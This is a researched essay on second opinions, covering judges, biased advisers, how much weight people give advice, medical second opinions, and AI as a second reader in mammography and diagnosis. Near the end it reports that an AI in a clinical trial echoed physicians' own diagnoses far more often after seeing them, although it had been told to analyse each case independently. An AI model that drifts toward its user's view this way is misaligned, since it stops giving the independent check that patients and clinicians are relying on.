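Levmore also points out that the judge who breaks a tie is no more likely to be right than the first judge was. In the example, two judges who agree are right 84 per cent of the time. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, and a third judge raises the chance of a correct decision from 50 to 70 per cent. A tie is therefore the best time to ask for another opinion. With the count at two to one, a fourth judge could at most produce another tie, so asking her is worthwhile only if the court is willing to ask a fifth as well. The same is true of doctors, provided that they are equally good and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Levmore also considers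 aims other than correcting errors in single cases, including the value of long-lasting rules.

His proposal gives the trial judge's opinion full weight, but the cases that reach an appeal court are not a random sample. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, argues that appeals reduce mistakes cheaply because the parties often know something about whether the court was wrong. If they tend to appeal when it was, the higher court has to review only some cases.

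The case for a tie-breaker is weaker when wrong decisions are more likely than right ones to get a second opinion. Suppose every judge is right 70 per cent of the time, and the losing side appeals against 40 per cent of a trial judge's 300 wrong decisions and 20 per cent of his 700 right ones. The court then hears 260 appeals, and the trial judge was wrong in 120 of them. If the first appeal judge wants to reverse a decision, she is right two times in three, and having another judge break the tie raises that only to 70 per cent. A patient who seeks a second opinion because the first diagnosis did not seem to fit her symptoms is in a similar position. If such doubts tend to be well founded, the first doctor's opinion deserves less weight than his general record suggests, and she has less need of a third doctor when the second disagrees with him.

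## How asking and listening can spoil the answer

Two doctors who would have made different mistakes can make the same one because of how a patient consults them. She may show the second doctor the first one's diagnosis, ask a question that assumes it is correct, or go from doctor to doctor until one agrees with her. Even a good second opinion does not help if she ignores it.

### Advisers who know the first verdict

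A second doctor often receives the first doctor's diagnosis with the patient's file. *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022) reports a randomised trial of how seeing an earlier diagnosis affects the second one. 149 dermatopathologists, who diagnose skin disease under a microscope, each read 18 biopsies that ranged from benign to invasive melanoma. At least a year later, they read the same 18 again. For a random subset of the biopsies, they also saw another pathologist's diagnosis, which was always either more or less severe than their own first reading. For the rest, the researchers told them that no earlier diagnosis was available.

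Pathologists sometimes change their minds without prompting, so the trial compared the two groups of slides. Those who saw a more severe diagnosis were 1.52 times as likely to raise the severity of their own (95 per cent interval 1.34 to 1.73), and those who saw a less severe one were 1.38 times as likely to lower it (1.19 to 1.59). Some changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one. The effect was about as strong among pathologists who had said that earlier diagnoses did not influence them at all.

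Hearing a first opinion may sway some doctors more than others. Vashitz, Pliskin and colleagues (2012), in *Do First Opinions Affect Second Opinions?*, asked 332 doctors in Israel to choose treatments for eight imaginary patients, and told some of them what another doctor had recommended. Orthopaedic surgeons who heard that a colleague favoured an intervention chose more interventional treatments themselves (odds ratio 1.44). Neurologists showed no clear effect, and experience made no difference in either specialty.

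Even a slight influence from the first opinion makes the second less useful. The patient with the tumour, whose first doctor had said "malignant", gained 3.8 from asking a second doctor who is right 90 per cent of the time. Suppose the second doctor now knows the first verdict and adopts it in a third of the cases where he would have disagreed. Out of 1,000 patients, he prevents 180 needless operations, down from 270, and wrongly calls 47 malignant tumours benign, down from 70. The gain from asking him falls to 2.5. His agreement also raises the probability of malignancy to only 84 per cent, instead of 95.

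Joann Elmore, who led the trial, recommends in UCLA Health's *Want a second opinion?* that second readers not see the first diagnosis if the goal is an independent opinion. But the first diagnosis is also evidence, and most of the pathologists preferred to have it. To keep both advantages, the patient can ask the second doctor to write down his own diagnosis, then show him the first one and ask whether he would change anything. This takes longer, and he may be reluctant to revise what he has written.

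Blinding also removes a social pressure if the doctor does not know whose opinion he is checking. The review *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology* describes interviews with 26 Dutch cancer and blood specialists. When they gave second opinions, they avoided reporting minor disagreements to protect their relationship with the referring doctor.

A language model can review its own work in a fresh session, without the conversation that produced it. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) found that one such review plus one by another company's model caught 57 per cent of 150 planted errors, while two fresh-session reviews by the original model caught 43 per cent. However, the other model may have been a better reviewer, since two of its reviews did almost as well as one from each model. Song also excluded part of the baseline data because its origin was uncertain.

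### Questions that contain the mistake

An adviser who has never heard the first verdict can still miss what the asker missed, because of how she words her question. If the conservationist asks a colleague how much cactus the moth will eat, he may correctly answer "nearly all of it". He may also have seen an introduced insect attack native plants, but the question gives him no reason to mention it. She gets an accurate answer and comes away thinking an expert has approved her plan.

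Hiding the first verdict from the person giving the second opinion does not prevent this. Hiding it also does not help when the asker supplies flawed evidence, such as a biopsy from the wrong part of a mole.

An open question makes it easier for the adviser to mention what the asker left out. The hiker could say, "I want to reach the hut before dark. How would you go?" If she asks only whether the river path is shorter than the ridge, the ranger can truthfully say yes without mentioning anything else about the routes.

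Open questions are more work for both people. The colleague may list ten possible dangers, nine of them harmless, and the conservationist has to look into each one. The answers are also hard to compare. One adviser may talk about native plants and the other about the cost of breeding moths, so neither confirms or contradicts the other. If she asked both "Will the moth eat native plants?", she could at least see whether their answers match.

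Blinding an adviser to the plan also prevents him from criticising it. Asking the questions in the right order mostly solves this problem. The conservationist can first ask her colleague what he would do about the cactus, then describe her plan and ask what might go wrong, and finally ask for the number she needs. Asking for the number first would reveal which plan she has in mind.

### Choosing an adviser who agrees

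People often have to choose an adviser without knowing how accurate he is, but they can observe how often he agrees with them. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, cite evidence that people judge AI advisers by this agreement when they have no information about performance. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) compares two models of how people might rate advisers without feedback. One uses only the rate of agreement, and the other also uses how confident people were in their own answers before they heard the advice.

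An asker can judge advisers by how often they agree with her if she is usually right and her errors and theirs are independent given the truth. If she is right on 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions, an adviser who is right on 90 will agree with her 66 times and one who is right on 70 will agree 58 times, so she will prefer the better adviser. But if she is right on 40, an adviser who is right on 90 will agree with her 42 times and one who is right on 60 will agree 48 times, so she will prefer the worse adviser.

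Shared errors can mislead an asker even if she is usually right. The table describes two advisers to an asker who gets 30 out of 100 questions wrong. The like-minded adviser repeats 20 of her 30 mistakes and makes 5 of his own.

| Adviser | Agrees with her | Is right | Reveals her mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 66 times | 90 times | 27 of 30 |
| Like-minded | 85 times | 75 times | 10 of 30 |

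She will trust the like-minded adviser more, although he is less accurate and reveals far fewer of her mistakes.

She can avoid this by choosing an adviser before she knows what he thinks about her question, based on his record on questions whose answers are now known. Few advisers have such a record, though. She could also let someone else choose, but that person may pick an adviser who knows less about her problem.

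### Asking until someone agrees

Someone who chooses good advisers can still misuse them by asking one after another until she hears what she wants. Suppose she is wrong about a yes-or-no question, and each adviser is independently right 80 per cent of the time. The chance that three in a row will correct her is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. So if she is willing to ask up to three, she has about a 49 per cent chance of finding one who endorses her error.

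The table compares this habit with two other rules in 1,000 cases where she starts out wrong.

| Rule | Cases where she keeps the error | Average number of advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Ask one adviser and accept his answer | 200 | 1 |
| Ask up to three and stop when one agrees with her | 488 | 2.4 |
| Ask until two advisers agree with each other, and accept their answer | 104 | 2.3 |

Asking until someone agrees with her takes more than twice as many consultations as asking once, and leaves her wrong more than twice as often. The results may be worse with real advisers, because a question that misled her may mislead them too. If each adviser is wrong half the time on the questions she gets wrong, the chance that at least one of three will endorse her error is 88 per cent.

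Asking several people is harmless if the person asking counts every answer. Suppose she was 70 per cent confident at the start, two advisers disagree with her and the third agrees. Her confidence should fall to 37 per cent. If she forgets the two who disagreed, it will rise to 90 per cent. Someone else who hears only that an expert agreed with her cannot correct exactly for the missing answers. But if he knows that she would have asked up to three people, he should be 83 per cent confident that she is right, not 90.

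It is therefore safer to decide in advance whom to ask and when to stop. The third rule in the table still allows for a tie-breaker. But a fixed rule can stop her too early, for example when two advisers agree but a third knows something neither did. She could reopen the question for new evidence, though she would then have to judge honestly what counts as new.

### Advisers with something to gain

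A mechanic who recommends a large repair may also be paid to do it. Economists call messages *cheap talk* when they are free to send and the listener cannot check them. In *The (Human) Sampler's Curses*, Thordal-Le Quement shows that the option of asking again can make cheap talk less informative.

His simplest example has three equally likely states, which could stand for a car that needs a small, medium or large repair. The owner wants to pay for the right one. She can ask two mechanics, who both know which repair the car needs. An honest mechanic also wants her to get the right one, but a biased mechanic wants her to get the largest one, and she cannot tell which kind she is talking to.

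Suppose she has promised to ask only one mechanic, and he knows it. An honest mechanic tells the truth, and a biased one says "large". She can believe "small" and "medium" completely and has to be suspicious only of "large".

Now suppose she can ask another mechanic, and does so whenever she hears "large". If the car needs a small repair, a biased mechanic who says "large" risks having an honest colleague expose him. If he says "medium" instead, she will believe him and stop asking. When more than half of mechanics are honest, "medium" is the better lie. But once biased mechanics use it, she can no longer trust it, even when an honest mechanic says it. In the arrangement that remains, honest mechanics say "small" for a small repair and "large" for a medium or large one.

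She therefore has to choose between one detailed answer and two crude ones. We can number the three repairs −1, 0 and 1 and measure her result by the average squared error of her decision, which would be 0.67 without advice.

| Honest mechanics | She has promised to ask only one | She is free to ask a second |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.14 | 0.17 |

When 90 per cent of mechanics are honest, she does better if she gives up the right to a second opinion.

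Thordal-Le Quement identifies three "curses", which also appear in a more general version of the model. The asker can be worse off when there are more experts, when consulting them becomes cheaper, and when more of them are honest. The third curse appears when the share of honest mechanics rises from 49 to 51 per cent. At 49 per cent, a biased mechanic has less reason to fear a second opinion, so he still says "large" and "medium" remains reliable. The asker's average squared error is then 0.300. At 51 per cent, "medium" is no longer reliable and the error rises to 0.327.

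Thordal-Le Quement acknowledges that these results depend on strong assumptions: every expert knows the truth, every biased expert pushes in the same direction, and the asker can't check anything. Her promise to stop after one opinion also helps only if the mechanic believes it, and he has little reason to, because she would gain by breaking it.

Asking both experts at the same time may be easier. Thordal-Le Quement describes a model by Li (2010) in which experts who answer simultaneously give the same reports as they would if the decision-maker asked only one of them, so consulting two raises her chance of hearing from an honest one. Letting the second expert see the first one's message usually makes his own less informative, which is a reason to keep strategic advisers from seeing each other's answers too. The drawback of asking simultaneously is that she has to consult both experts even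 when one would have been enough.

Advisers who share information cause a different problem. Battaggion and Karakoç (2022), in *On the bright side of correlation information transmission*, study two experts who answer at the same time and may both be biased. Their model fits a manager estimating what share of customers will like a new product, when any share is equally likely beforehand. Each of two advisers has spoken to one customer, possibly the same one, and reports "liked" or "disliked".

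If the advisers spoke to different customers and tell the truth, the manager's best estimate is 75 per cent after two reports of "liked", 50 per cent after one of each, and 25 per cent after two of "disliked". If she knows that they spoke to the same customer, matching reports give her less information, so her estimate is 67 per cent after two reports of "liked" and 33 per cent after two of "disliked".

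This affects the temptation to lie. Suppose one adviser wants her estimate to be 10 points too high. If the customers were different, changing his report from "disliked" to "liked" raises her estimate by 25 points. That puts it 15 points above his target, while the truth would leave it only 10 below, so he tells the truth. If the customer was the same, the lie raises her estimate by 17 points. That puts it 7 points above his target, which is closer than the truth would leave it, so he lies.

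However, shared information can help if many advisers are so biased that they always say "liked". If two advisers have spoken to the same customer and only one says "disliked", the manager knows that the other is lying. If they spoke to different customers, the other might be telling the truth, so she has to give his report some weight. The benefit of sharing is tiny in this example. If 80 per cent of advisers always say "liked" and the others are truthful, two reports reduce her expected squared error by 7.32 per cent when the customer is the same and 7.25 per cent when the customers are different. If only half of advisers always say "liked", different customers are better, with a reduction of 20.5 per cent compared with 20.0 per cent for the same customer. Someone who does not know how biased her advisers are should still usually prefer separate sources.

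### How much weight people give to advice

Psychologists study listeners with *judge–adviser experiments*. A person makes an estimate, hears an adviser's estimate and then makes a final one. The *weight of advice* is

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

For example, if the hiker measures 15 kilometres on her map, her friend measures 18 and she settles on 16, she has given his advice a weight of one third. If the two are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best weight is one half.

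People usually give another person's opinion less weight than their own. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) called this *egocentric discounting* and examined it in three studies in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combined 129 sets of data with 17,296 participants and found that people gave advice an average weight of 39 per cent. The weight was 48 per cent when the description of the adviser suggested high quality, 37 per cent when it was neutral and 32 per cent when it suggested low quality. The true average may be lower, because they found signs that studies with low weights had gone unpublished, and because researchers usually record a weight of zero, rather than a negative one, when a person moves away from the advice.

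Giving an adviser's estimate a weight of 39 per cent would do little harm if people did it every time. With two equally good, independent estimates, that weight removes 48 per cent of the expected squared error, compared with 50 per cent for equal weighting. But people can average 39 per cent without ever using that weight. Someone who keeps her own estimate 61 times in 100 and adopts the adviser's the other 39 times removes none of the expected error unless she can tell which estimate is better.

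Soll and Larrick showed in 2009 that many people choose between their own estimate and the advice when averaging the two would serve them better. *Seeking advice* cites their experiments among several in which people combined the two only some of the time. In Soll and Larrick's model, the best strategy depends on how much the judge and the adviser differ in ability, how likely the judge is to notice which of them is better, and how much their information overlaps.

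People seem to understand averaging when their own opinion is not involved. *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* reports an experiment in which participants often ignored advice when they revised their own estimates, but averaged when they combined two other people's estimates, even though they had received the same feedback about accuracy in both cases. Two common explanations are that people know their own reasons but not the adviser's, and that they think too highly of themselves. Neither adequately explained the difference in this experiment.

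Not knowing how good an adviser is doesn't fully explain why people underuse advice either. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) had 89 people judge which way a cloud of dots was moving, with advice from seven artificial advisers that differed in accuracy and confidence. Participants learned the correct answer after every judgement. In one of the two experiments, the researchers also described each adviser's abilities and the participant's own. People relied more on better advisers but still gave their own judgement too much weight, which hurt their performance most when the adviser was good.

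Giving advice little weight can be sensible outside the laboratory. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues that people bring habits from a world in which some advisers mislead them and trusting too much can do serious harm. This reasonably justifies discounting advice from a mechanic who profits from large repairs, but it does not explain why people discount an artificial adviser whose accuracy they know.

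Adding advisers does not solve the problem, because Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel note that people give a group of advisers about the same total weight whether it contains two, four or eight. Suppose everyone is equally accurate, all errors are independent, and a judge gives the advisers' average a weight of 40 per cent. Her expected squared error is 44 per cent of what it would be without advice if she has two advisers, and 38 per cent if she has eight. If she weighted everyone equally, including herself, it would be 33 per cent with two advisers and 11 per cent with eight.

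### Second opinions on an AI's advice

Someone with advice from an AI system can make the mistake of following it when it is wrong (*over-reliance*) or rejecting it when it is right (*under-reliance*). Lu and colleagues tested whether a second opinion reduces these mistakes. Participants recruited online decided whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative, with advice from an AI that was right about 15 of them.

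In the first experiment, with 428 people, some participants also saw another person's judgement of every review. The researchers had collected these judgements beforehand and grouped them by how often the person agreed with the AI. All three groups of second opinions reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance, and none significantly changed accuracy. When the second opinions came from the people who agreed with the AI most often, over-reliance fell by 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by 6. But the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so these participants accepted, on average, 0.6 fewer of its wrong answers and rejected 0.9 more of its correct ones.

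One reason for the poor result is that the second opinions were not very good. The people who agreed with the AI most often were right on 72 per cent of the reviews, and those who agreed least often were right on only 42 per cent, which is worse than chance. Even when someone from the best group disagreed with the AI, the AI was right 57 per cent of the time. A participant who could see only the two verdicts would therefore have done best to follow the AI every time. She could gain from a disagreement only if it led her to read the review more carefully.

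In the second experiment, some of the 516 participants were told that the second opinion came from another AI model. This made no clear difference. Over-reliance fell in three of the four groups that saw second opinions, under-reliance rose in all four, and accuracy was significantly lower in two of them.

The third experiment had 336 participants, and those outside the control group saw a second opinion only if they clicked a button. Across all participants, under-reliance still rose, but the fall in over-reliance was no longer statistically significant. Only about a third of those with the button ever used it. Lu and colleagues matched 31 of those who used it with similar participants from the control group. These 31 could consult the people who agreed most with the AI. Their over-reliance was 47 per cent, compared with 61 per cent among their matches, and their under-reliance was not significantly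 higher.

This is the most encouraging result in the three experiments, but it also has the weakest evidence. The comparison was exploratory, and people who choose to ask may differ from others in ways that matching does not capture. They were also not much better at knowing when to ask, requesting a second opinion on 51 per cent of the reviews the AI got wrong and 47 per cent of those it got right.

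*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an experiment that split an AI's advice into parts that could contradict each other. Participants made the right decision 61.8 per cent of the time when they saw only the overall advice, and 66.9 per cent when they also saw the separate parts and explanations. They had become more willing to follow the AI, but no better at telling good advice from bad. The AI was right 75 per cent of the time, so they would have done better by always following it.

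Several AI advisers that all agree can put pressure on a listener. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, asked 260 people to predict a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. Participants answered once, saw the predictions of one, three or five simple AI models, each right 70 per cent of the time, and then answered again. Three advisers led to better decisions than one on income (73.7 against 70.6 per cent correct) and dating (68 against 64 per cent), but not on reoffending. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

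The table shows what participants with three advisers did when most of the advisers contradicted their first answer.

| | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept a correct answer when all three advisers were wrong | 21% | 42% | 32% |
| Kept a correct answer when two of the three were wrong | 60% | 75% | 65% |
| Switched to the correct answer when all three were right | 90% | 54% | 59% |
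| Switched to the correct answer when two of the three were right | 46% | 31% | 37% |

A single dissenting adviser made people much more likely to keep a correct answer, but also less likely to give up a wrong one. Deferring to a unanimous panel is reasonable if its members make mistakes independently, but these advisers had learned from the same 500 past cases, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked.

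Writing down one's own view before hearing advice is a common safeguard, since it shows the asker whether she has changed her mind and gives her a chance to ask why. But everyone in this experiment had recorded a first answer, and most still abandoned a correct answer about income when all three advisers were wrong. In tasks with a single adviser, a written estimate can instead lead the asker to give the advice too little weight. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists anchoring on one's own first estimate among the likely causes of this discounting. An asker who knows she tends to discount advice can decide how much weight to give it before she hears it, or give both written estimates to a colleague to combine. If she or the colleague then adjusts the weight for an unexpectedly good reason, she loses some of that protection.

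## Whether medical second opinions correct errors or only change decisions

A second doctor who changes a diagnosis may be correcting a mistake or making one. Suppose that on a yes-or-no question the first doctor is right 80 per cent of the time and the second 90 per cent, and that their errors are independent given the truth. They will disagree about 260 of every 1,000 patients. The second doctor will be right about 180 of these, or 69 per cent, and wrong about the other 80. If patients always follow the second opinion, nearly a third of the changes will replace a correct diagnosis with a wrong one.

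| First doctor is right | Second doctor is right | Changes per 1,000 patients | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 260 | 180 | 80 |
| 80% | 80% | 320 | 160 | 160 |
| 90% | 80% | 260 | 80 | 180 |

The second doctor changes the same number of diagnoses in the first row, where he helps, and the last, where he does harm. When the doctors are equally accurate, he changes even more, and half of his changes are for the worse.

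On a yes-or-no question, the corrections minus the new mistakes equal the second doctor's number of correct answers minus the first's, even if their errors are not independent. The number of changed diagnoses is the corrections plus the new mistakes, so it isn't enough to determine whether patients benefited. With more than two possible diagnoses, the second doctor can also replace one wrong answer with another.

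### Counting changes

Most studies of medical second opinions count changes. Van Such and colleagues (2017), in *Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals*, used the records of 286 patients to compare their diagnoses on referral with their final ones. Primary-care doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants had referred the patients to the Mayo Clinic, an academic hospital in Minnesota, in 2009 and 2010. The two diagnoses were the same for 36 patients (12 per cent). The final diagnosis was a more precise version of the first for 188 (66 per cent) and distinctly different for 62 (21 per cent).

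Mayo Clinic announced that as many as 88 per cent of such patients go home with a new or refined diagnosis, and described the study as a measure of diagnostic error. But a refined diagnosis need not mean that anyone made a mistake. If a doctor refers a patient because he can't explain her anaemia, and the specialist finds a bleeding ulcer, the doctor was right to refer her. For the 62 patients whose diagnosis changed completely, the study used the hospital's own final diagnosis as the standard. The hospital's specialists were probably right more often than the referring clinicians, since they could run more tests and already knew what the first clinician thought. Nobody knows how many of the 62 changes were corrections, though most may well have been.

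*Patient-Initiated Second Opinions* (Payne, Singh and colleagues, 2014) reviewed research on patients who sought a second opinion themselves. Of the 41 articles the reviewers read in full, only seven reported how often the two opinions agreed. The second opinion usually confirmed the first, but 10 to 62 per cent of second opinions led to a major change in diagnosis, treatment or prognosis. The reviewers concluded that the accuracy of the second opinion is generally unknown, because few researchers had followed the patients to find out.

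The range is so wide partly because a change of treatment is much more common than a change of diagnosis. *Outcomes of second opinions in general internal medicine* (Burger, Westerink and Vrijsen, 2020) studied 173 patients at a hospital in Utrecht. Only 13 per cent received a new diagnosis, but 56 per cent started a new treatment. A later review, *Patient-initiated second medical consultations*, describes lung cancer patients whose two opinions differed on the diagnosis in 9 per cent of cases and on the treatment in 37 per cent. A new treatment is harder to count as the correction of an error than a new diagnosis, because both treatments can be reasonable, and doctors may prefer different ones for financial reasons, as in Halasy and Shafrin's model.

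In *Clinical value of second opinions in oncology*, reviewers examined 120 cancer cases and found 13 in which the diagnosis had changed in a way that mattered for treatment and prognosis. The second opinion judged the disease more advanced in four patients and less advanced in five, and gave the other four a more precise diagnosis. The reviewers worked separately and agreed almost perfectly about which diagnoses had changed. Their agreement shows that the changes took place, but not that the new diagnoses were right, since they could have agreed just as well about a change for the worse.

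### When the second opinion is its own standard

Some studies treat the second opinion as correct by definition. *The value of a specialized second-opinion pathological diagnosis* reports on 138 cases in which specialists re-examined tissue from the mouth and jaw. In 59 cases (43 per cent), the specialists disagreed with the original pathologist in a way that would change the patient's treatment or outlook. The second opinion counted as the definitive diagnosis in all 59.

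Treating the second opinion as the truth can make one of two equally good doctors look perfect. If each is right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, they disagree on about 32 per cent of patients. A researcher using this method will report that the first doctor was wrong 32 per cent of the time and the second was never wrong, although each was wrong 20 per cent of the time.

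Patients who seek second opinions are unusual. Payne and colleagues list persistent symptoms and dissatisfaction with a consultation among patients' reasons for seeking one. Suppose the first doctor is right about 800 of 1,000 patients, and that half of the 200 misdiagnosed patients and a tenth of the others see a second doctor. If the second doctor is right 90 per cent of the time, 98 of these 180 patients, or 54 per cent, will get a different diagnosis, and 90 of those changes will be corrections.

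But people may also seek a second opinion because their cases are hard for every doctor. If each doctor is right only 55 per cent of the time on such cases, two doctors will disagree on about half of them, and only half of the changes will be corrections. A researcher who counts changes would get nearly the same figure in both situations. *Second opinion for degenerative spinal conditions* reports that the second opinion differed from the first surgeon's diagnosis for 228 of 485 patients, or 47 per cent. This is close to both hypothetical results, so we can't tell from it whether the second opinions were nearly all improvements or no better than the first.

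### Two radiologists and one mammogram

Researchers can tell whether a second opinion corrected an error or only changed the decision if they can check both against evidence that comes from neither doctor, such as a biopsy or the later course of the illness. The same evidence can help explain why second opinions improved accuracy. If the final decisions are no more accurate than the second doctor's own answers, following the more accurate doctor is enough to explain the improvement. If they are more accurate than either doctor's answers alone, the fact that the doctors made different errors must have contributed.

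Breast cancer screening provides a standard for judging whether a second opinion was correct, because doctors biopsy suspicious findings and many missed cancers come to light later. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, many screening programmes require two radiologists to read every mammogram independently. If they disagree, a meeting or an arbitrator may settle the case.

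A hypothetical example shows what a second radiologist can add. Suppose 70 of 10,000 women have cancer. Each radiologist recognises 70 per cent of cancers and wrongly suspects cancer in 4 per cent of healthy women. All errors are independent, given whether each woman has cancer.

| Procedure | Cancers found | Healthy women called back |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | 49 | 397 |
| Two readers, with a call-back if either is suspicious | 64 | 779 |
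| Two readers, with a third to settle disagreements | 55 | 46 |

The programme finds more cancers and raises far fewer false alarms with an arbitrator than with one reader. The radiologists are equally good, so the whole gain comes from the fact that they make different errors.

Radiologists' errors are not independent. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the German screening programme detected only about 70 per cent of cancers between 2011 and 2016, even with two readers. Some of the missed cancers were probably invisible on the mammogram, so more readers would not have found them.

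### AI as a second reader

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, a program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and helped radiologists find suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*).

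The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a screening misses them and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The table also includes detection rates from *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis.

| | Two radiologists | Radiologists with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
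| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In the trial, AI support increased cancer detection without increasing false alarms, and it reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent. Its effect on interval cancers is less certain. The trial aimed to show that the interval cancer rate with AI was not more than 20 per cent higher, and it succeeded. The observed rate was 12 per cent lower, but the confidence interval runs from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher.

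Radiologists with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer came to light before the next screening. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have stayed hidden until at least then. Finding them early may have saved some women from more serious disease, but others may have been *overdiagnosed*, meaning that their cancers would never have harmed them. Sánchez points out that MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. So the radiologists were right that these women had cancer, but nobody yet knows how many benefited from the diagnosis.

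MASAI also doesn't show whether AI support helped because the program was more accurate than a radiologist or because it made different mistakes. The trial had no group in which the program read mammograms alone, and the radiologists who saw its marks may have read more carefully. Other data suggest that different mistakes played a part. In the study of different versions of the program, the older version, which MASAI used, gave its highest score to 45 per cent of interval cancers, which radiologists had missed. But it gave a lower score to about 13 per cent of the cancers that radiologists had found.

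ScreenTrustCAD, an earlier study that the report on third readers describes, gives a clearer answer. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had found it suspicious. Adding the AI as a third reader was better than conventional reading. The AI could only add cases to those the radiologists had chosen, so any extra cancers it helped find were ones both radiologists had missed, and the gain in detection came from the AI and the radiologists making different errors.

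Regularly getting a second opinion may also affect how well doctors work alone. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors using AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 54.8 per cent of colonoscopies, compared with 40.4 per cent without it. But in another study, doctors' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent after they began using it routinely. That study compared two periods without a randomised control group, so something else may have changed between them.

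### Pooling physicians and language models

Most diagnostic questions have more than two possible answers. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) tested combined opinions on 2,133 written cases in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*. Each case's author had supplied the correct diagnosis, and a board of medical professionals had checked it before anyone else tried the case. Physicians had submitted more than 40,000 answers through an online platform, each a single diagnosis or a ranked list. Five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, gave their five most likely diagnoses for the same cases.

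A formula then combined the lists. It gave a diagnosis one point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third of a point for third and so on, and multiplied those points by a weight for the accuracy of the list's source. All physicians' lists had the same weight.

A single physician failed to list the correct diagnosis in 49 per cent of cases, and a group of five failed in 22 per cent. The physicians counted equally, so this gain came from their different errors. It would have been larger if they had missed diagnoses independently, because all five would then have missed the right one in only about 3 per cent of cases. (The comparison is rough, since a correct diagnosis can also drop off the group's list when the formula combines the answers.)

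Groups that included both physicians and models did better than groups of either kind alone. Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician, so a physician who consulted one benefited partly from its greater accuracy. But adding a single physician also improved every model. When a model missed the correct diagnosis, an individual physician listed it 30 to 38 per cent of the time. When both were wrong, a physician and a model were less likely than two models to rank the same wrong diagnosis first. Part of the gain therefore came from physicians and models making different errors, which spread points over many wrong diagnoses while the correct one collected points from several sources.

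Accuracy still mattered. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician, and the best model gained least when physicians joined it. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so physicians may have less to add to newer ones. Zöller and colleagues warn that the platform's editors may have favored instructive cases over routine ones, so the gains are probably smaller in ordinary practice. They suggest a clinic could ask another physician only when the first disagrees with the models or is unsure, much as Levmore would add a second appeal judge only to break a tie.

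### Advice before or after the doctor's own diagnosis

Unlike a formula that takes every answer into account, a doctor has to decide whether to accept advice. In one randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on written cases and those without it scored 74 per cent, though GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, used the same cases to test whether a more structured consultation would work better, and whether it mattered if physicians saw the AI's answer before or after writing down their own. They assigned 70 American physicians to one order or the other and gave them a version of GPT-4 that compared its analysis with theirs and criticised both. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from marked the diagnoses, reasoning and proposed next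 steps.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians before they consulted the AI | 75% |
| AI second, after the physician's answer | 82% |
| AI first, before the physician's answer | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant overall, but the trial was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

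Everett and colleagues also counted how many changes were for the better and how many for the worse, which few studies of second opinions do. After the physicians who had answered first consulted the AI, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases, by a total of 102 points, and fell in 12, by a total of 13 points. About four in five score changes were therefore improvements. Some of the improvement may have come simply from looking at the case again, because the baseline was the physicians' own first answers.

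The gain probably came from consulting a more accurate source, since neither group did better than the AI alone. When the physician answered first, the physician and the AI had little chance to correct each other's errors. Everett and colleagues had reported in an earlier version that, in a sample of those cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when it had not seen a physician's answer. The AI had moved towards the first opinion much as the pathologists did, even though it had been instructed to analyse the case independently.

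*Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) compared the same two arrangements without randomising the doctors. The AI system, PULSE, searches the medical literature before diagnosing. It gave the correct main diagnosis in 47 of 82 difficult hormonal cases (57 per cent), while junior specialists working alone averaged 35 per cent.

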